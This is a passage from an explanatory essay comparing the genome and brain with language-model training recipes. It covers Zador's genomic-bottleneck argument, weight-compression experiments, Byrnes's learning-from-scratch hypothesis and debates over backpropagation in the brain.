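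Whether the theory is compact also depends on the data. Simon and colleagues say that models often seem to learn from a small set of statistics about their data, though no one yet knows which statistics matter for natural text. The theory could be short and still make detailed predictions if a few measurements of a body of text were enough to predict what a model will learn from it. But if every ability depends on its own peculiar features of the text, the theory will need a separate explanation for each one, and will have to include the complexity Sutton describes.

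## Evidence from genomes and brains

Animals, the other known case of intelligence, also appear to combine a short recipe with long learned content. The human genome would fit on a memory card, but the adult who grows from it has about a hundred trillion connections between brain cells, which nobody can summarise. If the same split describes both animals and language models, that would largely meet the generality condition. But scientists who accept these figures disagree about how much of an adult brain's content was already in the genome.

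### Counting the bits in a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares what the genome can hold with what a full wiring list would need. DNA has four letters, so each position holds at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, which gives it a capacity of

2 × 3 × 10⁹ = 6 × 10⁹ bits

or 750 MB. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. To record a synapse, a list has to identify the neuron it leads to. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so the whole list takes

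10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

A list of the brain's synaptic connections would take about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Recording the strength of each synapse would make the list longer.

Small animals don't face this limit. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) does the same calculation for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table with one bit for every possible connection takes 302² ≈ 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The wiring is also largely the same from one worm to the next, so the genome may in effect contain a complete list of its connections.

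The calculation proves that the human genome can't list the brain's synapses one by one. But the missing detail needn't come from experience, because a rule can be much shorter than the wiring it produces. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size, and a few lines of code and a random seed can produce 7 billion starting weights.

The calculation also doesn't show that every synapse matters. For experience to have determined the whole list by age 30, about 950 million seconds after birth, it would have had to set about 4 million bits of wiring per second. Chance events during growth presumably determine many of those bits, and a brain in which those events had gone differently might work just as well. The wiring that matters could then have a far shorter description than the full list.

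The genome can also hold over 2,000 times as much information as nanochat's code, so it is not especially short for a recipe. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a language model can store 2 bits of facts per weight. At that rate, the genome could hold as much as a network with 3 billion weights. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, and the size of that part is unknown, but this upper limit leaves room for a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as a way of learning more.

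### The case for innate structure

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms, because learning alone would be too slow. One image system trained on over 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get that many answers. Other animals have much less time to learn. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse reared by foster mothers of another species still digs like its biological parents.

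Selection favours such abilities because animals can die while they are still learning. In a simple model by Shuvaev and colleagues, an animal's chance of surviving each period depends on how many mistakes it makes:

p(t+1) = p(t)[1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the probability that the animal is alive at time t, c(t) is the share of actions it gets right, and α sets how dangerous mistakes are. Suppose α is 0.1 and each period is a day. An animal that gets 98% of its actions right from birth has a 94% chance of surviving its first 30 days. One that averages 75% while it learns has a 47% chance. Learning is still an advantage where surroundings change faster than genes can. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

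Zador thinks the small genome may even be an advantage, because it has room only for general wiring rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome over 40 times the size of ours, so humans could have had a larger one. The comparison is weak evidence, because repeated stretches of DNA can lengthen a genome without adding much information.

His argument also affects what we should compare training with. Evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and the genome passes some of what it found to each newborn. Training a network from random weights has to supply both what an animal inherits and what it learns, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this as "supervised learning". If he is right, the genome isn't a recipe in the sense we have used for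 language models, because it already contains information from the world, such as a rat's aversion to fox urine.

Zador also claimed that only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's could match human abilities. In 2019, he could say that networks were nowhere near matching a four-year-old's language, reasoning and common sense. Language models have since become far better at language and many kinds of reasoning, using an architecture that engineers designed for fast translation, so his claim now looks wrong for those abilities. His other examples were physical, such as building a nest or stalking prey, and success with text doesn't show whether those require a brain-like structure.

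### Small networks that generate large ones

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether a small artificial genome can carry useful abilities. They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the large network's weights. The small network represents the genome, and the digits of a label represent surface molecules that help a neuron connect to the right cells.

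The researchers trained the large network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, then trained small networks to reproduce its weights. The imperfect copy became the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, they measured how well the large network did with the weights the small networks generated and no further training. The table also gives results for CIFAR-10 photographs.

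| Task | Weights in large network | Compression | Score with generated weights | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. Shuffling the digit network's generated weights reduced its score to 10%, so the small networks had learned where each weight belongs, not just how large weights tend to be. On the video game BeamRider, performance before further training remained excellent at up to about 3,500-fold compression.

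They had less room to compress a network that controls a simulated running cheetah. Ordinary training often taught the cheetah to tumble on its head or glide on its back, but with the weights compressed 4.9-fold, it ran normally. It also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. Compression had apparently removed tricks that worked only in the original conditions.

Generated weights didn't always help with new tasks. Weights generated for digits slightly slowed learning on clothing images. On the photographs, networks with generated weights began with a higher score but then improved at the same rate as networks trained from scratch.

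In these results, about 2,000 numbers carried nearly all the ability of 636,000, so we can't assume that whatever is too long for the genome to list must come from experience. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for a modular recurrent network, where the bottleneck produced solutions as good as those from direct training, with far more compressible weights. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant that encodes a range of likely values for each weight instead of a fixed one and performs better at high compression.

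But these ratios are far from the factor of 600,000 in the human case, and recognising digits requires little knowledge. Shuvaev and colleagues' method could in principle describe very large networks, because labels for 10¹¹ neurons need only 37 bits each. This does not show that a genome that small could generate a useful brain. They acknowledge that their procedure is biologically unrealistic. It uses gradient descent for both networks and writes what the large network has learned back into its genome, whereas children do not genetically inherit what their parents learned.

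### A brain that mostly learns from scratch

The same bottleneck can also be a reason to expect more learning. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that animals under tighter genomic constraints should be more adaptable after birth, because learning has to make up for what their genes can't specify. Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) argues for a strong form of this view, in which the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms and only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits are innate.

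The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more detailed version in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026. He defines part of a brain as learning from scratch if its output is no more useful than chance until it has learned something during the animal's life. He thinks over 90% of the human brain by volume learns this way. The cortex and striatum make up about 80%, and the cerebellum another 10%. But the hypothalamus and brainstem are useful from birth. In *Two subsystems*, he calls the parts that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem and the rest the Steering Subsystem.

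Learning from scratch doesn't require a blank slate. A transformer with random weights learns from scratch, but it already has an architecture, an update rule and settings, and Byrnes thinks the genome supplies the counterparts of these for the cortex. His definition of learning from scratch would even allow 50,000 different learning algorithms in different places. He expects something much simpler because he thinks all of the cortex, from vision to language, runs more or less the same algorithm. For example, three-layer cortex changes gradually into six-layer cortex, which suggests that both run variations on one algorithm, since two unrelated algorithms would have no useful intermediate forms.

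Much of Zador's evidence is compatible with this view. Mice react defensively to looming shapes without learning to, but Byrnes points out that a bird-detecting circuit in their brainstem connects directly to a circuit for running away. Some inherited behaviour may even depend on learning. Suppose a bird's brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for producing one. A learning system could learn to sing one by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up singing properly.

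Newborn behaviour is hard to interpret. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists human fetuses' recognition of face-like objects among the abilities that development seems to build in. Byrnes cautions that a newborn may already have learned in the womb, that the brainstem may control its behaviour, and that some well-known findings may be wrong. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

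Zador and Byrnes still disagree about the cortex. Zador expects it to have highly structured connections at birth, while Byrnes expects the equivalent of random weights, though he says he isn't sure how mainstream his hypothesis is. Specialised regions lie in much the same places in different people, and damage to one can remove a specific ability, such as recognising faces. This is good evidence for an innate layout, although a single learning algorithm might also put the same skills in the same places if each region always received the same kind of input.

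If he is right, the brain may have a compact learning rule, but its steering system could be much less compact. This system supplies goals and rewards, as the loss function does in a training recipe. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains that a learning machine can learn almost anything, and the steering system determines what it has to learn. A next-token loss fits on one line, but the steering system has many special-purpose circuits, including one that makes mice more aggressive after they win fights and one that increases a rat's appetite for salt after repeated shortages. Nobody has measured how long a full description of the steering system would be, but it could easily be longer than that of the learning rule.

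### Objective, learning rule and architecture

In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) argue that neuroscience would progress faster if it studied brains in the terms engineers use to specify networks: an objective function, a learning rule and an architecture. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) had suggested in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that the brain optimises many cost functions, which vary between regions and change as it develops. The 2019 proposal extends Lillicrap and Kording's argument about trained networks to brains.

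In *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) reply that the framework, which Saxe co-authored, offers "only the scantiest roadmap". They argue that even if optimisation produces the brain's computations, neuroscientists still need testable hypotheses about how those computations work, and lack general principles for choosing which architectures to try. Saxe and colleagues also worry that the programme would discard decades of detailed knowledge, such as how songbirds control their singing, and turn neuroscience into AI research.

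They also think researchers have exaggerated the resemblance between networks and brains. The best image networks explained about 60% of the variation in the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys, but networks that were much worse at recognising images explained only 5% less. In brain scans, the difference between trained and untrained networks was only about 5 to 10% for most visual regions. If a network with random weights predicts brain activity almost as well as a trained one, the match isn't good evidence that networks and brains learn in the same way. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted visual activity about equally well, so the match doesn't identify the brain's architecture or objective either.

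Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, attributes part of the dispute to a difference between two kinds of explanation. One explains how a network's training gave it the ability to recognise a cat, and the other explains how its units interact to recognise the cat now. She thinks the framework explains how abilities arise, while most neuroscientists want to know how the parts work. A theory of the recipe could therefore explain how abilities arise without answering the neuroscientists' main question.

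### Where brains and transformers differ

No one knows whether the brain uses anything like backpropagation. The difficulty is visible in the earlier network with two weights, a and b, whose product should equal s. The gradient of its loss for the first weight is

−(s − ab)b

The correct change to a depends on b, the strength of a different connection. A computer can look up b, but a synapse has no obvious access to the strength of another synapse further along the chain. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* notes that many scientists have considered backpropagation incompatible with biology since Francis Crick criticised it in 1989, but says there are long-standing proposals for reconciling the two. Saxe and colleagues agree that some candidates are plausible, but say they need testing.

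One possible test is to train animals to distinguish slightly different tilts. If their brains follow a gradient, the neurons that change most should be those whose activity best separates the two tilts. Under correlational Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, the most active neurons should change most. The two groups of neurons usually differ, because a neuron at its peak activity barely responds to a small change in tilt. Saxe and colleagues say existing results fit a gradient model well but don't determine the exact algorithm.

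Brains also learn from much less data. Someone who heard one token per second without a break would need about 174,000 years to hear the larger Olmo 3 model's pretraining text. Children see, touch and move as well, so this comparison leaves out most of their learning data. But networks that outperform people at video games have also needed many times more practice. Networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting, unless training mixes old and new tasks. People who take up the cello after the violin rarely forget how to play the violin.

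Evolution may explain some of the difference in data, but it can pass on only what fits in the genome. The rest would have to come from a better learning rule, a better architecture or more informative experience. If a better learning rule is responsible, current transformer recipes lack something that matters for efficient learning, and Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning.

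### If two recipes both work

If brains and language models are both intelligent, which Sutton would dispute, then neither recipe can be the general theory, because intelligence can be produced without it. A general theory would have to identify what brains and language models share and explain why their differences don't matter. Thompson describes an explanation of this kind in neuroscience. Many neurons with different molecular parts respond to electric current in the same way, and theorists can reduce the equations for all of them to one simple model that explains this shared behavior without including the molecules.

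Saxe and colleagues describe a similar result for learning. Children learn to tell animals from plants before they can tell roses from daisies. They often progress in sudden stages and make temporary mistakes, such as thinking that worms have bones. Simple networks with more than one layer do the same. They learn strong patterns first, like the earlier two-weight model, and broad distinctions are strong patterns because they account for more of the data. A single-layer network reaches the same final answers without going through these stages.

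The model contains nothing specific to brains or transformers, and its assumptions imply a fact about both children and networks. This doesn't prove that children learn by gradient descent, since another rule might also pick up strong patterns first. A few more results like this would be better evidence of generality than any correlation between network activity and brain scans.

The two cases may also share only a vague principle, such as "keep the changes that help", which would predict very little. And they aren't independent, because language models learn from text that human brains produced.
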